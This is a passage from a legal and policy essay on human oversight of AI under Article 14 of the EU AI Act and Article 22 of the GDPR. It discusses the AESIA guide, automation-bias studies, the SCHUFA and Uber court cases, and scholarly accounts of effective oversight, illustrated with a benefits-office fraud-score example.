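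The draft looks weaker on answerability. None of its headings mentions responsibility or accountability, although one covers reviewing who has been assigned oversight. According to DIN, the draft is also written mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Its section on measures for deployers to carry out will affect the benefits office only through what the provider specifies.

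If the standard becomes harmonised, its drafters will have decided what counts as enough understanding and enough time, which are partly political questions. Outsiders have limited means of following the drafting. DIN sells the draft from 105.20 euros, and in November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), an international counterpart still in development, contains draft guidance on human oversight that was open for comment until February 2026. However, an international text does not by itself give a presumption of conformity with EU law.

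### The Spanish guide

The most detailed official advice on Article 14 is a guide by Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025). The agency wrote it as part of a pilot "sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out compliance under supervision. The guide uses two worked examples, a smart insulin pump and a system that proposes amounts of social aid for families. It is not binding, and the agency plans to update it to reflect the Omnibus.

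Its most original proposal is a "forced error mode", a function that deliberately produces wrong outputs. The provider builds it in, and the deployer switches it on in a test environment, first before the system goes live and later for training. For example, the insulin system might propose a dose that doesn't fit a patient's abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The deployer then analyses the responses to judge whether its staff can supervise the system. AESIA rules out using the mode in live operation because a deliberate error could become a real one.

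This turns awareness of automation bias into something that an employer can observe. The guide also calls for overseers to be trained on the system, its interface and its risks, and to understand its capabilities and limitations "in detail". The training must be followed by an evaluation of whether people have absorbed it, whereas under Article 14 a provider could argue that a good course is enough even if nobody completes it.

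The guide's largest addition concerns responsibility. Article 14(4)(b) deals only with the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but AESIA reads it as also calling for people to be made aware that final responsibility for a prediction or decision lies with those who interact with the system. This is close to the second demand of tracing. The article itself contains no such demand, so a company could reasonably say that the law does not require it.

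The addition would still be unfair to the caseworker, who lacks the facts to decide well. Elsewhere, AESIA places final responsibility on the responsible people at both the provider and the deployer. This is fairer, but AESIA does not explain how to divide responsibility between them and the person at the screen.

AESIA narrows the choice of oversight mode that Article 14(3) leaves open. The agency usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and advises against fully automated action with human review afterwards. It also concedes, as the 2019 expert group did, that human intervention in every decision is often impossible or undesirable. The caseworker at the benefits office already confirms every flag, as AESIA recommends, but this did not help the woman who had escaped a violent partner.

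AESIA's advice on records and explanations would help her more. The guide recommends logging both what the system proposed and what the person did, which would let the office see how often each caseworker departs from the score. It also recommends counterfactual explanations, so in the aid example, a family whose application fails should learn what would have made it succeed. For the fraud score, such an explanation could show that the claim would have passed if the woman had moved less often, and that her reason for moving made no difference.

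The weak part of the guide is its closing list of 32 documents that companies should keep as evidence. The first 24 concern the requirements of other articles, including user manuals for monitoring those requirements. Only one item, a manual describing the function, deals with the forced error mode. The list does not include the test results, and the guide sets no pass mark, so a provider could document a well-designed test without showing that any overseer had passed it.

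### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), a short position paper, describes two ways to test whether oversight meets the law. An auditor can work through a checklist, checking for example whether the overseer has received training or whether there is a stop button. Or researchers can observe overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the decisions that need correcting. The following table applies this distinction to the five abilities in Article 14(4).

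| Ability | What a checklist can verify | What needs a test |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor the system | The overseer took a course and has the instructions | Whether she notices a malfunction |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Somebody told her about it | Whether she rejects wrong outputs after a long run of correct ones |
| (c) Interpret the output | The screen shows an explanation | Whether she draws the right conclusion from it |
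| (d) Disregard or reverse the output | The override works | Whether she uses it in the right cases |
| (e) Stop the system | The button brings it to a safe halt | Whether she presses it in time |

Checklists are cheap and suit some parts of Article 14 well. For example, auditors can check whether a stop button works without any expertise in psychology. But Langer and colleagues warn that an organisation can satisfy every item on a checklist and still have ineffective oversight. It is also hard to tell when a checklist is complete, because auditors could keep adding items, such as the overseer's skills or maximum shift length. It is unclear how often they should repeat the exercise, or whether signs of failure should trigger a new one.

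Experiments measure the right thing but are expensive. They require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a single study rarely settles a question such as which kind of explanation helps most. Results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and a software update or staff change may make them out of date. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding an experiment where the answers are unclear. This is sensible, though an office with tidy records may be able to answer the checklist clearly and so skip an experiment it needs.

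Suppose the benefits office tests its caseworkers on 100 flagged claims, of which it knows 25 are fraudulent and 75 are innocent. One caseworker clears 60 of the innocent claims and 5 of the fraudulent ones. Another clears all 100. She corrects every wrong flag but is useless as an overseer, because she also clears every fraudulent claim. The office must therefore record both kinds of mistake. Someone must also decide how many of each are acceptable, since neither Article 14 nor the Spanish guide does.

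The office would also learn almost nothing from the test about people who had fled violence. If 20 in 750 innocent claimants had moved for that reason, the 75 innocent claimants in the test would include about 2 of them. To include 50, the office would need about 2,500 flagged claims, or about 290 hours of work at seven minutes each. It could instead write such cases deliberately, like AESIA's forced errors, but someone would first have to think of domestic violence.

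The kind of error also matters. In both of AESIA's examples, a careful person can spot the mistake from the information in front of them, because the dose does not suit the blood values or the aid does not suit the family's income. The caseworker might do very well on errors like these. But if the office gave her pairs of claims that differed only in the true reason for moving, and did not show her that reason, she could only guess. That result would be useful because it would identify the missing information, rather than her diligence, as the problem.

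Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements have no agreed right answer to test against, a difficulty that neither method removes. Fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once, so an auditor must choose one before checking whether an overseer corrected an unfair output. Understanding and automation bias are psychological states, which are hard to turn into a standard. Without a standard, small companies may avoid AI because they cannot tell whether they comply, while other companies can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible.

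The paper reports no experiment of its own, so it cannot show how much formal compliance and effective oversight usually differ, though studies of overseers give some idea.

### What overseers miss

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe such oversight. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials could depart from an algorithm's advice, and others called for "meaningful" human input. Green found that the policies assume people can provide the oversight asked of them, which the evidence did not support. He argued that the policies therefore do harm, because they give false reassurance about faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the human overseers.

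Green proposed instead that an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would review both before the system went into use. Article 14 contains no such step. Green was writing about government, and a review of policies cannot show how often oversight fails in any particular office. Still, later experiments mostly support his doubts.

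The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one of the largest experiments on human oversight of AI. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The two groups were equally likely to follow the advice they received.

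This is nearly a direct test of the tracking condition. The researchers varied a morally relevant fact, whether the advice was discriminatory, and the overseers were equally willing to follow it either way. Their power to override the software did not make up for its discriminatory advice.

Part of the explanation may be a failure of *understanding* that teaching overseers about error rates would not fix. Discrimination often becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions, so a recruiter who sees the system prefer one man to one woman may find nothing odd about it. Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers should be able to monitor a system for anomalies, but this is hard for a person who handles one file at a time and would be easier for somebody with access to the totals.

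A hiring experiment in the United States suggests that the influence can be strong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with recommendations from simulated AI systems that favoured particular racial groups to different degrees. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, the participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them in up to about 90 per cent of decisions. The participants were recruited online and were not professional recruiters, so the exact figure may not apply to a personnel department. However, the Joint Research Centre's findings on professionals give little reason to expect that experience solves the problem.

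Failures of *attention* are different, because the overseer has the knowledge and information needed and still accepts a wrong output. Medicine provides the clearest cases, since researchers can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were about 82 and 45 per cent. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the experts were wrong more often than not when the suggestion was wrong.

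Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect among doctors who had training in AI. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of instruction, including how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases with help from a language model. Half of the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored about 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for those who received sound advice. The trial shows that a certificate in AI literacy is weak evidence that a person will catch mistakes. It was small and had no untrained group, so it cannot show that the training was useless.

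Staff may rarely override a system even when they have the authority and the means to do so. In Poland, job centres used a computer profile to decide how much help an unemployed person could receive. Clerks could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The reasons they gave included lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

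A low override rate does not by itself prove that oversight failed, because the profiles might have been nearly always right. The clerks' reasons for not overriding them are better evidence. Lack of time is a workload problem and belief in the computer's objectivity is automation bias, but a clerk who fears a supervisor is allowed to disagree and does not feel able to. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, participants likewise tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and they wanted guidance on when to override the AI. A recruiter who thinks her employer wants the system's choice may notice the discrimination and still accept it.

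An audit that records only whether the overseer accepted a wrong output would not distinguish between these cases, which need different remedies. More training will not help a clerk who sees the error but is afraid to correct it, nor will a promise of protection help a radiologist who never saw it.

### Designs and training that help

Changing when people see an AI system's advice can reduce their reliance on it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI system on a nutrition task. Some saw the advice with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice first, wait for the advice to appear, or ask for it. These last three designs, which made people think for themselves, reduced overreliance more than explanations did.

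That finding is awkward for providers who hope to satisfy Article 14 with a good explanatory screen. The benefits office shows its caseworker which factors raised each score, which may make the score more persuasive without improving her judgement. The office could instead hide the score until she has read the file and recorded her own view, though the file would still not contain the woman's reason for moving.

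The participants in that study disliked the most effective designs, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. A provider whose customers want quick decisions therefore has a commercial reason to choose a less effective design. Article 14 does not clearly prevent this, since a screen with explanations and an override arguably enables oversight. A standard that required providers to compare designs, not just describe the one they chose, would make a less effective design harder to defend.

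Short exercises may help too. In Wilson's experiment, participants who first spent a few minutes on a test of their own unconscious associations were about 13 per cent more likely to choose candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job. This gain is modest and may wear off, and it is unlikely to cancel the effect of a strongly biased recommendation.

If people follow a fair system as readily as a discriminatory one, as the Joint Research Centre's result suggests, correcting the system will probably help applicants more than asking a recruiter to watch it. The recruiter is still needed to catch errors that the provider did not foresee, which is roughly the role that Article 14(2) gives to oversight.

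Authority is harder to build into an interface, and managers have more influence over it than providers do. AESIA recommends a log that shows the system's proposal beside the human decision. This could help if the office used it to find caseworkers who never disagree with the system and asked whether they had enough time and felt free to do so. But if a manager used the log to find those who disagree most and question them about their productivity, the others would soon learn to confirm the flag.

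## Data protection law and its separate test of meaningful human involvement

European data protection law has its own rule about human involvement in automated decisions, which is much older than the AI Act. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Regulators and courts have therefore had to decide how much a human must do before a decision stops being solely automated, and they require the human involvement to be "meaningful". The rule appears to have developed separately from the concept of meaningful human control, despite the shared word.

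### A rule older than the weapons campaign

Article 22 replaced Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a similar right against automated decisions that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or work performance. The directive came eighteen years before Article 36 published its critique of British weapons policy.

The Commission's reasons for the 1995 rule closely resemble the Delft account. In the explanatory memorandum to its amended proposal of 1992, the Commission warned that a human decision-maker might give too much weight to a machine's apparently objective result, and so abdicate his own responsibilities. This describes both automation bias and a person who no longer sees the decision as his own. But the directive only gave people a right against decisions in which no human took part, and did not require anyone to be aware of their responsibility.

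The GDPR uses the word "meaningful" to describe information that people receive, such as information about the logic behind a decision. The Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body on data protection, later applied the word to human involvement in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Its members may have known the phrase "meaningful human control" by then, but their explanation of human involvement mentions neither weapons nor the two conditions. Article 22 does not use the terms human "in" and "on" the loop, although *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) points out that they have a long history in the weapons debate. The test therefore resembles meaningful human control, but there is no evidence that it derives from that concept.

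### What the reviewer must do

Article 22 permits solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent. If an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

An organisation can avoid these rules by having a human take the decision, which gives it a reason to appoint one for show. To prevent this, the Article 29 Working Party said that human oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying computer-generated profiles without any actual influence on the result does not count as meaningful oversight.

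The 2017 draft instead called for the reviewer to consider all the *available* input and output data, according to the law firm Allen & Overy's *WP29 draft guidelines on profiling and automated decision-making under the GDPR*. The firm objected that few people are qualified to fully assess how an algorithm works. That objection seems too strong, because a reviewer can be competent to change a decision without understanding every calculation behind it. The change from "available" to "relevant" could matter more. A fact can be relevant even if nobody has collected it, so an organisation can no longer defend a poor review by pointing out that its reviewer read everything in the file.

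In the benefits office, suspending payments for six weeks is at least close to a legal effect, since the Working Party lists the denial of housing benefit as an example of one. The caseworker has the authority to clear a flag and, after her course, probably the competence. But she does not know why the two claimants moved, which is the most relevant fact about them. If she also confirms nearly every flag, the office's decisions may count as solely automated. The office would then need a law authorising them, and that law would have to let claimants give their side, so the woman who had escaped a violent partner could explain her changes of address.

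If the caseworker instead thinks carefully and clears a third of the flags, her involvement is more likely to be meaningful. Article 22 then probably no longer applies, and the woman loses her right under it to be heard. The woman could therefore end up worse off with a better caseworker, who still does not know why she moved.

### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted Article 22 in 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and passes the score to lenders. SCHUFA assigns a person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as the group did.

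In the CJEU case *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused the applicant, known as OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and explained in broad terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it made no decisions, since its customers decided whether to sign a contract. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

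The Court of Justice held that calculating the credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a consumer's application when the score is too low. Because the score played a determining role, SCHUFA's automatic calculation was enough to count as an automated decision. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

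The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have done so because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. As with the programmers and commanders, one party understood the system and another made the decision. The Court placed legal duties on SCHUFA, the company with the knowledge, but did not require anyone there to feel answerable for a refused loan.

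The Court relied on how often a low score led to a refusal. It did not examine whether the bank's employees had read the files, how long they had taken or whether they could have approved the loan. This makes it difficult to avoid the law by having an employee sign off on automated decisions, but it also treats careful and careless reviewers alike. An employee who investigates every application thoroughly may still refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because the scores are accurate.

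It is less clear how far the reasoning extends to a single organisation that both calculates a score and acts on it. According to DataGuidance, Hamburg's data protection commissioner took the view on the day of the judgment that an AI system's suggestions could count as decisions if they played a significant role. That might cover the fraud score, although the gap that worried the Court would be smaller there, because the claimant only has to ask the office.

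A later case concerned what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that her credit score was good. In February 2025 the Court held that people in her position are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. It suggested that a company could provide this by telling them how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the 2020 vehicle experts recommended for investigating crashes. Such an explanation can show what a system responds to, but people receive it only after the decision and if they ask for it.

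### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement much more closely when it ruled on 4 April 2023 in three cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case involved four drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights*.

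Uber replied that humans had made the final decision. Software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and then two members of the company's risk team examined the case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. As written, this procedure was close to what the regulators had asked for.

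In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that there was sufficient human intervention because two employees had to agree before a driver lost his account, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. But the appeal court found that the reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

The drivers had no personal contact with the people who judged them. WageIndicator's *April 2023* also notes that no example or figure was given for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver after a warning and a temporary block, and then decided on the basis of that conversation. An accusation of fraud usually depends on facts that the accused can explain. Two employees who never ask for that explanation are in much the same position as the caseworker, and requiring them to agree does not supply it. The same problem could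 arise under the AI Act's two-person check for biometric identification.

The court found that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not shown enough. The other two cases mostly concerned processes with no comparable human review. The court treated assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores as automated decisions. LatestLaws reports that the District Court had already found in 2021 that Ola used an entirely automated system to deduct money from one driver's earnings.

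The drivers won a right to information, including the factors behind a decision and their relative weight. In the Dutch case note *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) calls this a partial victory. He welcomes the requirement that the explanation be full enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision, and the court's refusal to let trade secrets justify complete silence. But he criticises the court for limiting the right to solely automated decisions. An algorithm can play a crucial part even when a human formally decides, and the person affected then has just as much reason to want an explanation. The Austrian authority had taken the broader view in 2020.

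Metikoš identifies the weakness that also harmed the woman with the careful caseworker. The AI Act has since reduced this weakness for some high-risk systems through the right to an explanation in Article 86. The proposal he was discussing had no equivalent right.

Uber did not immediately provide the information after losing the case. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, by the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the District Court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply. In a separate class action, a foundation now claims that Uber breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention, according to Rechtspraak.nl's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*. If the claim succeeds, it will be hard to solve the problem by adding a reviewer, because nobody can seriously consider each of the thousands of rides that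 a platform allocates in a city every day.

### Changes in Britain and the EU

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the regulators' phrase into law by treating a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

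The Act defines meaningful human involvement more clearly than EU law does, but the definition matters less because the Act also relaxes the restriction on automated decisions. It keeps the general restriction mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health. Organisations can take other significant decisions automatically on a wider range of legal grounds, provided that they inform people and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

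Britain's Information Commissioner's Office had already explained in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection* (2023) that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation and take additional factors into account. In March 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance that went further by considering the technology, the work process and the organisation's governance as well as the reviewer. Under that approach, an inspector could criticise the benefits office for allowing seven minutes per claim, even though the caseworker can clear any flag with one click.

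In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could treat such a decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The Working Party had taken a stricter view and did not accept automation as necessary if an effective and less intrusive method existed. The proposal would keep the word "solely" and would not define meaningful involvement. The 2026 Omnibus on AI is a separate law that amends the AI Act, not Article 22.

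### The five questions

The vehicle rules and Article 14 mainly protect interests that the public has defined in advance, such as safety and fundamental rights. Data protection law protects these too, but Article 22 also lets the affected person present reasons that nobody anticipated. This can improve tracking in a way that testing cannot, because the claimant can mention domestic violence even if the provider of the fraud score never thought of it. It only helps if someone listens to her explanation and the explanation can change the result.

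The GDPR requires less proof of responsiveness. Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, and the Working Party wants them to record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs, but neither of these tests responsiveness. For example, a log showing that a caseworker clears a third of all flags proves that she has influence, but not that she clears the right flags.

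The reviewer's competence partly satisfies the demand for understanding. She must know enough to change a decision, but she may not need to know that the score is unreliable for people with irregular incomes. Article 22 does not require her to realise that she is answerable, so she could pass the test while believing that somebody else is responsible for the decision. The test therefore requires one person to have both authority and competence, but not the awareness of being answerable that tracing also requires.

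### One decision or the whole design

Some lawyers expect experience with the GDPR to help companies comply with the AI Act. Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher quoted in Andrews's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, suggests using the GDPR's requirement of meaningful human involvement as a guide. That is reasonable advice on authority and competence, but the two laws regulate different things.

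| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 14 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Solely automated decisions with serious effects on a person | High-risk AI systems, even if a human takes the final decision |
| Main question | What did a human contribute to this decision? | Does the design allow people to oversee the system? |
| Who must comply | The organisation responsible for the decision | The provider |
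| Effect of adding a competent reviewer | The article may no longer apply | The duty remains |
| Rights for the affected person | Usually a human review, a hearing and a chance to contest | None in the article itself |

Baum and Laux distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal roles. A human in the loop works like a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without her, whereas a human on the loop works like a switch, because she can change or stop a process that runs without her. They observe that lawyers widely read Article 22 as requiring the gate, while Article 14 requires a kind of switch and a real capacity to use it.

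A gate, which requires human approval for every decision, may not protect people better than oversight from outside the process. The person who approves each decision becomes part of the routine, and a caseworker who handles one file at a time is badly placed to notice a pattern across many claims. Somebody outside the process can notice such patterns more easily and can correct more than the output. Baum and Laux list the AI system, the reviewer's tools, the reviewer herself and the organisation around her as possible targets for correction, so an overseer could change the score or give the caseworker time to telephone.

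The design approach also works where no one can approve each decision in time. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, which happens too fast for a human to correct, but a human can adjust its sensitivity beforehand. For the school shuttle, it is more useful to ask whether someone could have recognised the danger of low sun and changed the route or the settings than to ask what the supervisor contributed to a particular braking decision.

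These are good reasons to think a duty on design can prevent more harm, particularly harm that follows a pattern, but they do not make Article 22 redundant. Article 14 concerns only whether oversight is possible, while under Article 22 the Amsterdam court could examine what Uber's reviewers had actually done as well as what its protocols said. For a single claimant with an unusual reason for moving, a hearing before someone who can reverse the decision may also help more than a well-designed dashboard.

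Both laws could rely on the same employee. Baum and Laux warn that one person may be both a necessary part of a decision and its overseer, and they treat this as a design problem. If the benefits office gave the caseworker both jobs, she would have to confirm flags and also notice when she was confirming too many.

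## The dispute over whether the law weakens the conditions

Scholars disagree about how much human oversight under the AI Act is worth. Some think Articles 14 and 26 contain most of what an effective overseer needs. Others think the Act replaces control with a procedure, or gives duties to people who are badly placed to carry them out. Even some work on meaningful human control suggests that conditions such as tracking and tracing are a poor standard for judging any law.

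Few of these scholars apply the Delft account to the Act. One of the closest titles is a 2024 chapter by Beck and Burri on the move from "human control" in international law to "human oversight" in the Act. It appears in a handbook that Santoni de Sio co-edited. Most recent writing on Article 14 uses its own framework, so readers have to work out its implications for tracking and tracing.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

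Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from what oversight is for. They take its main objective to be reducing risk, as Article 14(2) does, and propose that a person can do this reliably if she meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** she can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an office that ignores whatever she does.
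- **Epistemic access:** she knows enough about her situation to recognise the risk and to know what would reduce it. This may include social or cultural knowledge.
- **Self-control:** she can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention lacks it.
- **Fitting intentions:** she wants to do the job properly. A racist who oversees university admissions and overrides high rankings for people of colour may meet the other conditions, but not this one.

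They define anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control as morally responsible, and so arrive at the formula "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Each condition is a matter of degree, and several people can share the responsibility.

Sterz and colleagues find most of these conditions in the AI Act. The powers to override and stop a system in Article 14(4)(d) and (e) reflect causal power and self-control. The abilities to understand the system and interpret its output in (a) and (c) reflect epistemic access. Awareness of automation bias supports epistemic access and self-control, and the competence, training, authority and support in Article 26(2) contribute to epistemic access and causal power. Only fitting intentions have little direct equivalent, because the Act regulates actions rather than motives, though its penalties give people a reason to comply.

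Sterz and colleagues do, however, criticize Article 14(4) of the Act as a loose collection of items that covers a system's output but not its input. They also object that it singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases matter too. Courts will have to decide what "effectively" means in Article 14(1), and they offer their four conditions as a definition.

That definition could help the woman whose benefits the city suspended. Epistemic access includes knowledge of the situation as well as the system, and the caseworker lacked it because she did not know why either claimant had moved. A court that adopted the definition could find the oversight ineffective, which would be hard to establish from the list in paragraph 4 alone. The provider could still blame the office for the failure.

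### How the four conditions relate to tracking and tracing

| Sterz and colleagues | Closest part of the Delft account | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | None | The Delft account can accept a system that nobody can stop |
| Epistemic access | The first demand of tracing, understanding the system | Sterz and colleagues include the facts of the particular situation |
| Self-control | Guidance control, the source of both Delft conditions | The Delft account extends guidance control to the whole human-machine system |
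| Fitting intentions | Tracking, if it concerns normative reasons | Sterz and colleagues place the good reasons in the overseer |
| None | The second demand of tracing, awareness of being answerable | Sterz and colleagues can hold someone responsible who does not realise it |

Both accounts draw on Fischer and Ravizza, who held that a person can have guidance control, and so be responsible, even if she could not have done otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven follow them, which helps explain why they don't insist on a stop button. Sterz and colleagues cite guidance control for their condition of self-control, but they define it as being able to decide on any path of action. Together with causal power, this makes the ability to intervene central to their account. The AI Act does well by that measure because it gives overseers many ways to intervene.

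The four conditions are stricter than the Delft account in one case. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon has meaningful human control over it. Sterz and colleagues would not call her an effective overseer, because she does not intend to reduce the risk.

They are more lenient about awareness. Under their definition, a caseworker with enough power, knowledge and self-control is responsible even if her employer has told her that the decision belongs to somebody else. Their comparison with the Act can't show that the Act preserves the second demand of tracing, because they didn't look for that demand.

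The gap they did find is close to it, though. Whether someone's intentions fit her role depends partly on what she thinks her role is. The caseworker may sincerely want to sort claims well, but she would probably want something more if she believed she was deciding whether people could pay their rent. Incentives can also distort an overseer's intentions, as *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* points out. So on both accounts, the Act neglects the overseer's attitude to her job, although they describe the problem differently.

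*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) goes much further, claiming that Article 14 requires systems to operate under meaningful human control and leaves ultimate responsibility with human operators. Article 14 contains neither statement. The paper's proposed checks include whether an operator can take control and whether the system records its actions. The benefits office could pass both checks even if nobody there regarded the suspensions as their own decisions.

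### Procedure in place of control

Koulu (2020), in *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, warned that human oversight could become an "empty procedural shell". In her view, oversight appeals to lawmakers because it resembles how institutions already make decisions, and because digital records can easily confirm that a person pressed a button. These records do not show that the person protected anyone. In a companion article, Koulu argued that EU policy documents did not reflect earlier research on how badly people control automation.

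She was writing before the Commission proposed the AI Act, so she was criticising policy papers rather than Article 14. The Act meets part of her objection by requiring competent overseers with authority, but her point about records still applies. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can meet the literal terms of a logging duty and still fail to support oversight. For example, a log might show that the caseworker confirmed a flag at 10.42 without showing whether anything on her screen could have told her about the violent partner.

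Koulu's deeper concern is that officials will lose the discretion they need when a case does not fit the routine. Automation moves decisions from the officials who meet the public to the people who design the system. She concedes that rules and internal guidelines have always limited officials' freedom, and that many routine decisions need no discretion.

The Delft account can also accept this move, since it allows a designer to exercise control from far away. But a designer can provide only for the exceptions she has thought of, while tracking requires a response to whatever reasons are relevant in the circumstances. Tracking therefore supports Koulu's objection in unusual cases. Somebody must have time to notice that a claim is different, and seven minutes per claim leaves little. Koulu cites Rouvroy's suggestion that apparent inefficiencies in court procedure, such as pauses, may give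 people room to exercise discretion.

Other critics also want more than the presence of a human. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* accepts that oversight is necessary but argues that the Act relies on problematic assumptions about human judgment, access to knowledge and institutional responsibility. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* calls for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. It warns that without such assessment, oversight could leave the people affected worse off.

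### Duties that do not match knowledge

Enqvist (2023), in *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act*, described the Commission's proposal as the first general and sharply worded oversight requirement in European law. But she found it unclear in places about who must oversee what, and when. She also questioned its reliance on providers to secure the oversight infrastructure.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find similar problems in the final Act. The provider identifies the oversight measures but may know little about where its customers will use the system. The deployer knows the setting but mostly carries out the provider's measures. Corrêa and colleagues consider the appointed overseers, who come last, the weakest link. The Act doesn't oblige providers and deployers to cooperate before the system is first used, although the provider can later get information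 from deployers through its monitoring duties.

The benefits office, for example, can hide the score until a caseworker has read the file, but only if the provider has built a screen that allows it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, likewise describes an asymmetric division of responsibility between providers and deployers for dealing with automation bias.

This division threatens tracing because it can leave the knowledge in one company and the responsibility in another. One person who learned enough from both companies could still meet the condition. Corrêa and colleagues propose that providers and deployers work out the oversight measures together before the system goes into use, which the Act allows but does not require. They also argue that the deployer's freedom to organise its own oversight brings an obligation to specify and test the overseers' tasks. That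 would be a good rule, but it is a generous reading of a clause that only preserves that freedom.

AI agents make the allocation even harder because they carry out a series of actions with little human involvement. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that reacting to what agents do may not be enough, and that a framework for anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14(4). It also raises the question of who should be responsible for such oversight. Under Article 26(2), deployers must assign competent people, but those people can anticipate an agent's actions only if the provider has designed the agent to allow this.

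### Whose idea of fairness

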